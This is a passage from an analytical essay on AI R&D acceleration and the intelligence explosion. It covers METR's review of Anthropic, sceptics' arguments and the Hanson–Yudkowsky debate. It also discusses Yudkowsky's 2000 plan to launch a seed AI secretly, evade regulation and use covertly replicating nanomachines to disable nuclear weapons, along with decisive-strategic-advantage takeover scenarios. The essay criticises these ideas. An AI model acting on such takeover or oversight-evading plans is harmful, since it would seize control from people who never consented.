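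Anthropic combines the results of many tests into a single score, its own version of an index created by Epoch AI. METR estimates that from October 2025 on, this score rose about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress in one. Anthropic's own estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher because METR included newer models that the company hadn't released.

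The confidence interval makes the result look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, and got estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

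Most of METR's team still judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They relied partly on non-public evidence, and said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. This makes the result somewhat more credible, since they weren't trying to confirm something they already believed.

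METR then looked into what had caused the speed-up, and confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. But another employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, a number it describes as a guess.

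The 80 percent is AI's share of the acceleration, not its share of the research. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1, so without AI Anthropic would be working at a pace of 1.2. AI therefore makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2), mostly by helping human researchers. METR heard of some early signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

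This arithmetic also helps to explain an apparent conflict with Anthropic's August report, in which the company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but, as Benzinga (2026) summarised it, not twice as fast as it would be without AI. A company can double its pace without AI alone having doubled it. Even so, the public version sounded more certain than the private one that METR read. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a best estimate of just below 2 in the private version, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

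METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as finding that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

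### What METR could not publish

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. METR could publish its main conclusions and point out where they depended on missing material.

Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might give rivals a roadmap. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

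His argument has some force, because a recipe for speeding up AI research would do what people who fear an explosion want to avoid. But it also means that an outside economist who suspects that returns are falling can't examine the data and dispute the central finding. That finding is that METR saw no important bottleneck, whether in algorithms, computing power or data, that would stop progress over the next 12 months. METR also said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and that it wasn't confident in the current one.

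Infobae lists other limits that METR acknowledged. The index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real research. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. But progress could speed up more than METR expects as AI takes over more research tasks.

### Why sceptics read the same year differently

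In September, before METR's report came out, Ramez Naam argued that no intelligence explosion was imminent. According to a summary on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, Naam said OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short stretches of the research process. He expected diminishing returns to make each gain in AI's ability speed up research by less than the last, and he argued that keeping progress accelerating would take exponentially more chips and money. He also saw no sign that AI progress was speeding up.

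The last point seems to contradict METR because the two track different sets of models. Epoch's public index follows the best model from any company. Its top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch measures an average of 14 points a year since September 2024, so the pace of the public trend came nowhere near doubling in the last year. METR followed a single company and included models that nobody outside it could use.

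A company can double its own pace while the frontier advances steadily. For example, the best public model might gain 14 points a year while a slower company speeds up from 7 points a year to 14. This may be part of what happened at Anthropic, given METR's remark about the company's slow earlier years. But Mowshowitz argues that although anyone who looks only at public models might see one jump, with Mythos, in an otherwise unchanged trend, the unreleased internal models make that reading hard to defend.

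The choice of starting date also matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of AI ability and checked which best predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. AI progress did speed up compared with the years before such models, but this may be because people found a better method once, which can raise the pace without creating a feedback loop.

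The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated. According to Smith's summary, they object that each unit of progress requires more resources than the last. They fitted an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

This is compatible with METR's main finding, because METR measured progress per year and Garicano and Imas measured progress per dollar. If a company spends four times as much on research and advances twice as fast, each step costs twice as much. The pace may fall back if the spending stops growing, unless AI cuts the cost of research faster than the research gets harder. The main question the published evidence leaves open is whether AI is already doing that. METR reports no strong diminishing returns inside Anthropic, while Garicano and Imas find signs that new ideas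 are getting harder to find in the wider field. Anthropic can see data that might reconcile these findings, but METR, Garicano and Imas can't.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, expects the loop to become strong very suddenly. He says models went from being unable to reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours, and he thinks AI research resembles mathematics. In both fields, persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring subjects uncover many easy gains, and a machine can practise thousands of times because it can check its answers. He also estimates that an automated researcher could do about 50 times as much work per week as a person, since it would work ten times as fast and around the clock.

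The figure of fifty is roughly right as arithmetic (168 hours a week instead of 40, at ten times the speed, gives 42). But it measures work done, and Anthropic's experience suggests that results grow much less than work does. Its engineers write eight times as much code and feel twelve times as productive, yet the company's models improve about twice as fast. Mathematics also differs from AI research in that a proof is finished once it has been checked, while a method that works in a small model may still fail in a large one.

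Mowshowitz takes the opposite view from Naam. He thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He is right that the measured speed-up was larger than many well-informed people had expected. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. But one year of faster progress is very little to extrapolate from, especially if a mixture of hiring, better methods and AI caused it.

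### What AI researchers expect

People who build these systems don't agree either. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviews took place in August and September 2025, a year before METR's investigation. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

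Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same path towards it, in which AI would first become very good at programming and then turn from an assistant into an independent developer. They disagreed about how soon this would happen, and the academics doubted explosive growth more than the people at the leading companies did.

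The "20 of 25" figure can't be taken as the opinion of the whole field, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and only about one in seven agreed to talk. They found some of the invitees by searching for papers on self-improving AI and others through personal contacts, including a training programme for AI safety researchers. People who think automated research is unimportant had less reason to spend an hour discussing it. The division between company and university researchers is also hard to interpret, because company researchers see unreleased models but work in places where belief in rapid progress is common and financially rewarded.

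The definition participants received may have made agreement easier. It described an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time and eventually without human help, leading to exponential growth in ability. But exponential growth doesn't require each step to be faster than the last, so two people could accept this definition while imagining quite different futures.

The participants' predictions about secrecy look rather prescient. Twenty gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could do AI research. Half expected companies to keep them for internal use, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government. The most common reason given for secrecy was that a released model would help competitors, and another was the shortage of chips. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might do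 work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries, so a company would gain more by using its chips than by selling access to them.

Those who expected public release replied that the companies have to show their investors growing revenue. A startup founder said the companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and that holding a model back is expensive. Both sides were partly right. Anthropic kept selling Claude, but METR found the clearest signs of acceleration in models the company hadn't yet released.

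### Would the economy show it?

If "singularity" means a transformed society, as it does for Kurzweil, evidence of it should appear outside the laboratories. Marcus sees no such transformation there. He mentions employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hire people again, which he calls the "Klarna effect". This is some evidence against the claim that the singularity has transformed work. It is much weaker evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research, because a company could improve its models very quickly for a year before most employers changed anything.

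Smith doubts that even rapid progress in AI would appear as a smooth rise in economic growth. A new technology usually has little effect until it is good enough to be worth adopting for a particular job. Productivity in that job then rises quickly and soon levels off. He cites research that found this pattern in electrification and in machines with built-in information technology. If AI follows the same pattern, productivity would jump in different parts of the economy at different times, and each jump would be small. Growth statistics could look ordinary while progress in laboratories was accelerating, or they could jump because a model had just become cheap enough for one large industry.

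### How to tell an explosion from fast progress

Smith also points out that AI's three-year rise from bad arithmetic to advanced mathematics doesn't count as an intelligence explosion. So rapid progress alone can't show that one is happening, and researchers would have to look for the feedback loop.

It is therefore worth watching whether the pace keeps rising. Suppose the year to October 2026 really brought two years of progress at Anthropic's old pace. If the new pace holds, three years, counting that one, will bring six years' worth of progress. If it doubles again each year, they will bring fourteen (2 + 4 + 8). The two cases look identical after the first year, so a second and third doubling would be much better evidence of a feedback loop than the first. Even then, as Ord warns, no limited run of measurements can establish how the curve will end.

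An AI company could also test the cause by giving some teams its newest model and others last year's, with the same number of people and chips, and comparing what each group achieved over several months. That would be a much better guide than asking employees how productive they feel. If teams with newer models kept pulling further ahead without needing more chips or staff for each gain, Garicano and Imas's worry about rising costs would be much weaker. If the gap stayed the same from one model to the next, AI would still be a useful research tool but would have stopped adding to its own acceleration.

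So far, the evidence that AI models are improving is strongest for tasks with clear instructions and results that are easy to score. Researchers could test whether models are also getting better at choosing worthwhile research by having them pick between proposed projects before anyone knows the results, then counting how often the chosen projects lead to a better model.

Finally, someone would have to measure the generation time. METR's report covers three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. These dates don't establish a cycle of about a month, because they don't show how long each model took to build, whether the training runs overlapped, or how much one model contributed to the next. A company could see whether the cycle was getting shorter if it recorded when work on each model began and which earlier models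 had helped with it.

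## Could someone bring it about by plan and impose it on everyone else?

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) is a complete plan for starting an intelligence explosion. It describes the technology, money and people needed to get from the software of that year to a machine more intelligent than any human. Yudkowsky, who was 20, wrote that he was explaining how to change the future, not predicting it, and that he intended to spend his life carrying out the plan. In *SITE*, the message announcing the plan on 1 January 2000, he gave 2010 as the target date, provided that work started soon.

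*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a sort of creed published the same day, defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology and who works to that end, so merely expecting a singularity was not enough.

### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because of nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that build things molecule by molecule. He guessed that without intervention it would arrive around 2010 and AI around 2020. He expected nanotechnological weapons to lead quickly to a war that might kill everyone, so he wanted a superintelligence to exist first. He set a target of 2010 and preferred 2005, though he admitted that neither was the most likely date.

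The plan ended with a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, and then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again. Yudkowsky worked backwards from there to find out what would have to come first:

1. Volunteers would write an open-source AI architecture, a set of programs that anyone could use and improve. They would also create a new programming language called Flare.
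2. Companies would use these programs to write and debug ordinary software more cheaply. An AI industry would grow up around them, as one had around the free operating system Linux.
3. The programs would learn to understand and improve their own code, and a research team would turn the best version into a seed AI.
4. The team would run the seed AI on a supercomputer, where it would improve itself past the human level.

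A nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would raise money and coordinate the effort. Yudkowsky guessed that $100,000 would be enough to get started. He thought the institute would definitely reach the singularity with between $100 million and $1 billion, and he hoped Silicon Valley's millionaires would adopt it as their favourite charity.

The early stages read like a real software project, with advice on patents, salaries and boards of directors. The later stages also had dates, but they depended on discoveries that nobody had made. Flare had no finished design, and the first version of the AI architecture was, in his words, "simply an idea". For the seed AI, the team would have to "add the spark of creativity", and he didn't explain how.

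### A quiet launch

Yudkowsky hoped the public would not pay much attention. In the easiest version of the plan, politicians would not interfere, television would not cover the singularity, and people who feared technology would be worrying about something else. He doubted that this would last, but he thought the project should perhaps reach the singularity without it ever becoming a public issue, if that was possible.

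He did have rules about honesty. Supporters writing for beginners could leave out the more alarming parts, but they could not say anything they didn't believe, and a reader who later learned the whole story should not feel deceived by the introduction.

He wanted supporters to oppose any attempt to regulate AI and to evade any rules that passed. He also wanted them to keep copies of their work in several countries so that the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China. If a government banned AI research completely, he thought programmers could work in secret and submit encrypted code under false names. He considered a complete ban in the United States unlikely unless the singularity became a major public issue, which he saw as another reason to keep quiet about it.

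The team would also launch the project quietly, renting a supercomputer without drawing attention to its purpose. If the seed AI succeeded, it would design molecular machines, probably within days, in a small laboratory in the institute's basement. Those machines would copy themselves in secret until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. Other people would find out about the singularity only then, when they could no longer refuse it.

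Yudkowsky didn't want to rule anyone. In the *Principles* he insisted that a Singularitarian could not want a private singularity, in which they became superintelligent first and left everyone else behind. They had to be willing to share humanity's fate, whatever it was. He also distrusted concentrated power, including his own, and wanted the engineers to be free to take the code and leave if the institute's board interfered.

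But he didn't think the deepest decisions about the singularity should be put to a vote, either among Singularitarians or worldwide. He argued in the *Plan* that these decisions "are, ultimately, engineering questions". He feared that once people treated the AI's goals as a political matter, every government and television commentator would demand a say, and he preferred the risk that the engineers would make mistakes.

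How to give a machine a particular goal is an engineering question, but engineers have no special expertise in choosing that goal or in deciding whether the chance of success justifies the risk to six billion people. A programmer isn't trained to judge how much danger a farmer in Kenya should accept. Leaving those decisions to engineers gives them political power, even if none of them wants it.

### What its author came to believe

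The Singularity Institute opened within seven months, on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which uses the institute's later name. By April 2001 Yudkowsky had added a note saying that much of the plan had been obsolete since the institute opened. The institute no longer intended to develop AI as open-source software and might not need an AI industry at all. A private team would build the seed AI in three stages. He attributed the changes to a better understanding of the problem, and kept the original strategy as a fallback in case the problem turned out harder than he now expected.

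The bigger change was in Yudkowsky's view of the machine's values. In 1997 he had argued that a superintelligence would be moral because it was superintelligent, which would mean that nobody needed to worry much about what goals to build in. He later criticized this view in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) no longer assumed it was true and tried to describe a design that would make an AI benevolent, but he did not slow his work toward building a superintelligence.

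He stopped in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls realizing that his 1997 proposals, to the extent that they were coherent enough to do anything, would have killed everyone. He had known that AI might go wrong, but hadn't really felt that it could happen to him. He had also told himself that if his project slowed down to work on safety, a more careless one would win. He now thought that people who say this can imagine losing the race much more easily than making a fatal mistake themselves. He also saw that being the best project available was no protection, because what it takes to build a safe AI doesn't depend on how well other projects do.

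Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments that making AI safe would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who did the safety work first would be unlikely to finish first. Another reader replied that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. Both could be right, in which case careful planning alone would not be enough to finish first with a safe AI.

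Yudkowsky has since moved to the opposite position. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international ban. He might be wrong now, as he thinks he was then. But his history counts against launching a singularity on one's own judgement, because he took years to find what he considers a fatal error in his reasoning, and a successful launch would have left him no time to find it.

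### What today's companies have scheduled

In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that the company might completely fail to meet these goals. OpenAI says it reached the first on time, and it is still aiming for the second.

Most of what OpenAI can schedule is spending and equipment. When Altman announced the targets, he said the company had committed to about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, at a cost of roughly $1.4 trillion over the years. A company can order chips, reserve electricity and decide when a training run will begin, but it can't guarantee that the resulting model will have good research judgement. It can keep training models until one seems to have it. OpenAI can therefore set March 2028 as a deadline for its spending and effort, but it can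 only hope that they produce the model it wants by then.

Even delivering an automated researcher on that day would not amount to a singularity, because no company fully controls the returns and delays that determine whether improvement keeps accelerating.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives odds rather than a target in *Automating AI Research*, a newsletter essay from May 2026. He puts the chance that a leading model will be able to train its own successor without human help at about 60 percent by the end of 2028, and 30 percent by the end of 2027. He reasons that AI research is mostly routine work, in which researchers enlarge a working system, fix what breaks and enlarge it again. AI systems are already good at many of these tasks, and if they can do all of them, they can advance the field without brilliant ideas, though more slowly than with them.

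Clark's main doubt is about creativity. When mathematicians gave a Google model around 700 open problems, it solved 13, and they found only one of the solutions interesting. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution four months after Clark's essay, which weakens this doubt, at least for mathematics. Clark says that if nobody has automated AI research by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach lacks something fundamental that people will have to invent.

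Clark's forecast is partly a statement of intent, since his company, Anthropic, is one of those that could make it come true. It also depends on nobody deciding to stop. He lists other companies with the same goal, including Recursive Superintelligence, a startup that had just raised $500 million. With this much money invested, he expects at least some progress, which is very likely. But nobody can predict from the money or the number of companies when a missing idea will turn up.

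### Can anyone plan a discovery?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict such ideas. His argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) runs roughly as follows:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict scientifically how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history, in so far as it depends on new knowledge.

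The argument depends mainly on the second premise. To predict a discovery in full detail, you would have to make it. Anyone who could have described in 1900 exactly how a transistor works would already have invented it. Popper claimed that this holds for any predictor, including a calculating machine. If he is right, a superintelligence could not plan its own future discoveries in detail either.

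In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky was sure that AI would not come from a few simple principles and a lot of hardware, and expected it to take a huge amount of original programming. Today's language models are much closer to the approach he rejected. He built his plan around a programming language that turned out to be unnecessary, and he could not have included the transformer, the network design behind these models, because Google researchers only published it in 2017.

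However, Popper's argument is about predicting what a discovery will be, and a planner may only need to know that some discovery will come. A computer can show that a large number isn't prime without finding what divides it. Anyone who then looks for a divisor knows that one exists and can work out the longest the search could take, without knowing what the divisor is. AI companies do something a little like this when they train larger models and see what new abilities appear, but they have no proof that any will.

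The economist Friedrich Hayek raised a different objection to planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that the knowledge an economy runs on never exists in one place. Millions of people each hold a little of it, about a particular machine, customer or shipment, and much of it goes out of date before anyone could report it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and people all over the world use less tin without knowing why the price rose. A central planner would have to collect all that information before acting.

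Yudkowsky partly accepted this in his original plan. He wanted open-source development and a whole industry because he thought no single project could write a mind, and because users would contribute ideas the planners lacked. In his revised plan, he gave the job to one private team instead.

Hayek's argument is a strong objection to planning how a whole economy will change once machines can do most work. It is a weaker objection to a single laboratory's plans, since companies in a market economy plan all the time and some of their plans succeed. Even so, an AI laboratory relies on much that it didn't plan, such as other people's published research, text that millions of people wrote for their own reasons, and chips from suppliers whose skills it doesn't have.

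### What the Manhattan Project had going for it

The American programme to build the atomic bomb is the standard example of a planned breakthrough. It took about three years after the army took charge, cost around $2 billion and worked. If Popper and Hayek were right about every kind of discovery, it should have failed.

But physicists made the central discovery before the project began. By 1939 they knew that a uranium nucleus can split and release neutrons that can split other nuclei. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb might need only about a pound of the right kind of uranium. Their figure was far too low, but it made a bomb look practical, and later work confirmed that one was possible.

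Even so, the project's leaders couldn't foresee which method of separating uranium would work, so they paid for several at once. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from reactors would go off too early in the simple bomb design they had intended for it, and they had to switch to a much harder one. The plan survived because it had money for alternatives and because success would be easy to recognize.

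Only part of this carries over to AI. The existence of human beings shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible, much as fission showed that a chain reaction might be. So a programme to build a machine as capable as a person has a known goal, and a company with enough money can try several routes to it. But nothing in nature shows that a mind can improve itself at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds human intelligence. And no test shows whether a very capable machine is safe as clearly as an explosion in the desert shows that a bomb works.

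Money and determination don't guarantee that a plan to bring about the singularity would succeed. In 1982 the Japanese government started a ten-year programme to build computers that would reason by logic. Its engineers built working machines, but these fell well short of the intelligent computers the planners had imagined, and the industry went in other directions.

A planner could reasonably set out to automate AI research, as AI companies are doing. Getting from there to an intelligence explosion is a further, uncertain step. A company could deliberately cause one, but it couldn't plan how the explosion would unfold.

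### Could one project decide for everyone?

To impose an intelligence explosion on everyone else, a project would have to start one and also get so far ahead that nobody else could catch up or interfere. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its owner dominate the world completely.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued with Yudkowsky in a long series of blog posts in late 2008 about whether that could happen. The posts appear in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" is their word for a sudden explosion of ability). Hanson begins with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asks what it would take to convince an investor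 that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson's test case is Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked text. The team had a head start of many years on perhaps the most powerful invention of the century and was using its tools to improve its tools, but it didn't take over anything. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concludes that a few key insights are rarely enough, since useful tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He asks why anyone who finds UberTool implausible should find a small team of AIs any more plausible.

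Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's loop was too weak because better tools made the team somewhat more productive but didn't change their brains. An AI that improves its own intelligence changes the intelligence that makes the improvements. He compares this with the arrival of human brains, which let one species take over from the rest.

Engelbart's failure is only one case, and it is weak evidence about machines that could do the research themselves. But human evolution is also a poor guide, because rival AI companies can copy each other's inventions, hire each other's staff and buy the same equipment, while chimpanzees could do none of this to keep up with humans.

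The two men agreed surprisingly well on what would decide the matter. Hanson listed the conditions that make the gap between the best competitor and the rest larger or smaller, and Yudkowsky accepted them and added more. Some of them are:

| Conditions that favour one winner | Conditions that favour many |
|---|---|
| Each success brings resources for the next | Competitors depend on one another for supplies |
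| A few crucial design choices decide quality | Quality depends on many small choices |
| A project's output quickly improves the project itself | Competitors can see and copy what works |
| The first to take a resource can keep others out | Competitors use the same standards |
| Rivals vary greatly in money and design | Owners hold shares in several competitors |

Hanson thought that history was moving towards the outcome in the right-hand column. Farming and industry spread much more evenly than earlier innovations had, mainly because knowledge leaked. AI companies still share suppliers and much of their basic technique, but they keep their best models and methods to themselves, as Anthropic did when it cut details from METR's report. If more research moves inside the companies, and AI does more of it, less knowledge will leak through conferences and departing employees.

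The value of a lead depends on how fast ability grows. Suppose two projects follow the same path and one is six months behind.

| Ability doubles every | The leader's ability is |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times the rival's |
| 3 months | 4 times the rival's |
| 1 month | 64 times the rival's |
| 1 week | about 67 million times the rival's |

A six-month lead could be unimportant or decisive depending on the speed of the explosion, which is why people who expect a very fast one worry about a takeover by one project and people who expect a slower one mostly don't. The table assumes that the rival can't close the gap in a day by stealing the leader's model.

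Greater ability also doesn't automatically turn into power. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, but it didn't use them to take over the world. At first it had very few, and most of its leaders and citizens didn't want to start another war. A project with a superintelligence would likewise need some way to act on the physical world before others noticed, which is what Yudkowsky's basement laboratory was for. It would also need to control the machine. Otherwise the machine would impose the outcome on everyone, including its makers.

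If the takeoff is spread across many firms and countries, no single project can impose it or stop it. Burtsev's reproduction number helps show why. Suppose ten laboratories each have a number of 0.8 from their own work and gain another 0.05 from each of the other nine. The number for the group is 1.25, so improvement runs away. If one laboratory quits, the number only falls to 1.2 and improvement still runs away. Five would have to quit to bring it down to 1.

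The present situation is somewhere in between. A handful of companies are deliberately trying to automate AI research, and each knows that the others are trying too. They have no joint plan, so it would be a stretch to say they are imposing a singularity together. But if one came, it would still result from choices that a few thousand people made without the involvement of several billion others.

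### Does everyone else have to agree?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI.

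The second condition requires public consent, even for a superintelligence that scientists agree is safe. That makes sense to anyone who thinks people have a right to help decide what kind of world they live in, as well as a right not to be killed. Even Kurzweil's happy version of the singularity, in which people merge with machines, would take away a way of life that many people like.

The institute also commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults. About 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, so it had a motive to choose questions that would favour its position. But Gallup found something similar in 2025, when 80 percent of Americans said they wanted rules for AI safety even if those rules slowed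 development.

These surveys are decent evidence that Americans haven't agreed to a race towards superintelligence. They are weaker evidence of what people would decide after thinking about it, since most respondents had probably never had to weigh a possible cure for their own illness against a risk of extinction. The surveys also cover only Americans, who are about 4 percent of the people a singularity would affect.

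People can consent to something whose results nobody knows. Patients do so when they agree to experimental treatments, as long as their doctors tell them the results are unknown and let them refuse. One objection to asking for consent to a singularity is that informed consent is impossible if Vinge is right that the world afterward is beyond our understanding. Another is that nobody held a referendum on electricity or the internet, and nobody could have described to voters in 1990 what the internet would do. But if people can't understand what they are agreeing to, that is normally a reason to be more careful about doing it to them.

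It is harder to say whose agreement would be enough. Requiring unanimity would give every person on earth a veto. A majority vote in one country would bind people in all the others, and there is no world government that could consent for everyone. The *Statement* leaves "strong" public support undefined. Its safety condition may also be hard to meet, because scientists might not be able to agree that a superintelligence is controllable until someone has built something close to one. Consent is still meaningful despite these problems. Democracies routinely decide about risky technologies through elected governments and regulators, which gives even the people who lose the argument a chance to make their case, whereas a secret launch would not.

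A second reply is that waiting is worse. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky argued that someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that delay would only mean that people already alive would die of old age. He mentioned that all four of his grandparents were living. He also suggested that even if a superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, creating something better might be a goal all humanity could share. Most people would surely have rejected that goal, and the suggestion shows that someone can sincerely act on other people's behalf and still go strongly against their wishes.

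People who die during a delay haven't consented to it either, though, so their deaths count too. Yudkowsky put the number of deaths at 150,000 a day, or about 55 million a year, out of the six billion people then alive. Suppose, very generously, that a singularity would end death at once if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. Then 55 million people, or 0.9 percent of the population, would die during a year's delay. If the delay lowered the chance of killing everyone by more than 0.9 percentage points, it would save more of the people alive at the time than it lost.

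A delay would lower the risk that much only if people used the time well. If they did nothing useful, it would only lead to more deaths. The case for caution is far stronger for those who also care about people not yet born. Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, if we count everyone who could live in the distant future.

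## Could governments or companies prevent it or slow it down?

Vinge thought nobody could delay the singularity. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote in 1993. People who oppose a halt to AI development still rely on his argument, including some who want to slow that development.

### Vinge's argument that nobody can stop it

His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Every advance in automation gives its owner an advantage over competitors, whether in business, in war or even in art.
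2. The advantage is so attractive that someone will pursue it whatever the law says.
3. So a country that forbids the work only makes sure that someone else gets there first.
4. So if a singularity is possible, it will happen.

Vinge thought governments couldn't prevent a singularity even if all of them understood the danger and were terrified of it. The only way he saw to avoid one was if it turned out to be impossible. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, the computers of 1993 might have been ten billion times too weak to match a brain. Hardware might then stop improving before it closed the gap, because engineers couldn't automate the design work. The world would have some very powerful machines but no runaway improvement, even without a ban.

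The argument also needs some premises that Vinge didn't state:

- A rival has the chips, money and skill to finish the work without help from the people who stopped.
- Nobody can catch a cheat in time to do anything about it.
- The advantage goes to whoever builds the machine.
- A delay isn't worth having. "It will happen" gives no date, so a ban that held for fifty years and then failed would fit Vinge's conclusion perfectly well.

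Vinge's own views make the third premise doubtful. He wrote that a superintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. A general who believed that would see no military advantage in building one.

Vinge could reply that the earlier steps do give an advantage, and that people may not know which step is the last. A company that would refuse to build a superintelligence might still build a slightly better programming assistant, and then another. This is the strongest part of his case, and it is why people who want to slow AI down look for limits that apply well before the dangerous step.

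### A race between two developers

A simple game shows how much depends on these premises. Suppose only two developers exist, A and B, and each can either hold back or race. The payoffs are invented for illustration, and A's are listed first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 2 instead of 1. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs Vinge is right, even if both developers are sensible and want the race to stop.

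Now suppose the developers share the danger, because a machine that escaped either one's control would harm both. The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2.5, and the other payoffs stay the same. If B holds back, A now gets 3 by holding back and only 2.5 by racing, so neither has a reason to break an agreement that the other is keeping. But if B races, A still does better to race. Joint restraint and an all-out race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

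If p is the probability that B holds back, A can expect

- from holding back: 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 2p
- from racing: 2.5p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p

Holding back is better only if p is above two-thirds. That requires a lot of trust in a competitor, and the threshold is harder to reach with more competitors. If A is 90 percent sure that each of five rivals will hold back, and their decisions are independent, A can be only 59 percent sure that all five will.

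Verification helps by reducing both the gain from cheating and the loss from being cheated. Suppose inspectors have an 80 percent chance of catching a secret racer early enough for the other developer to start racing too, which leaves both with 2. The average payoff then falls from 2.5 to 2.1 for a developer that cheats alone and rises from 1 to 1.8 for the one that held back. A now needs to be only about 18 percent sure that B will hold back for holding back to be its better choice.

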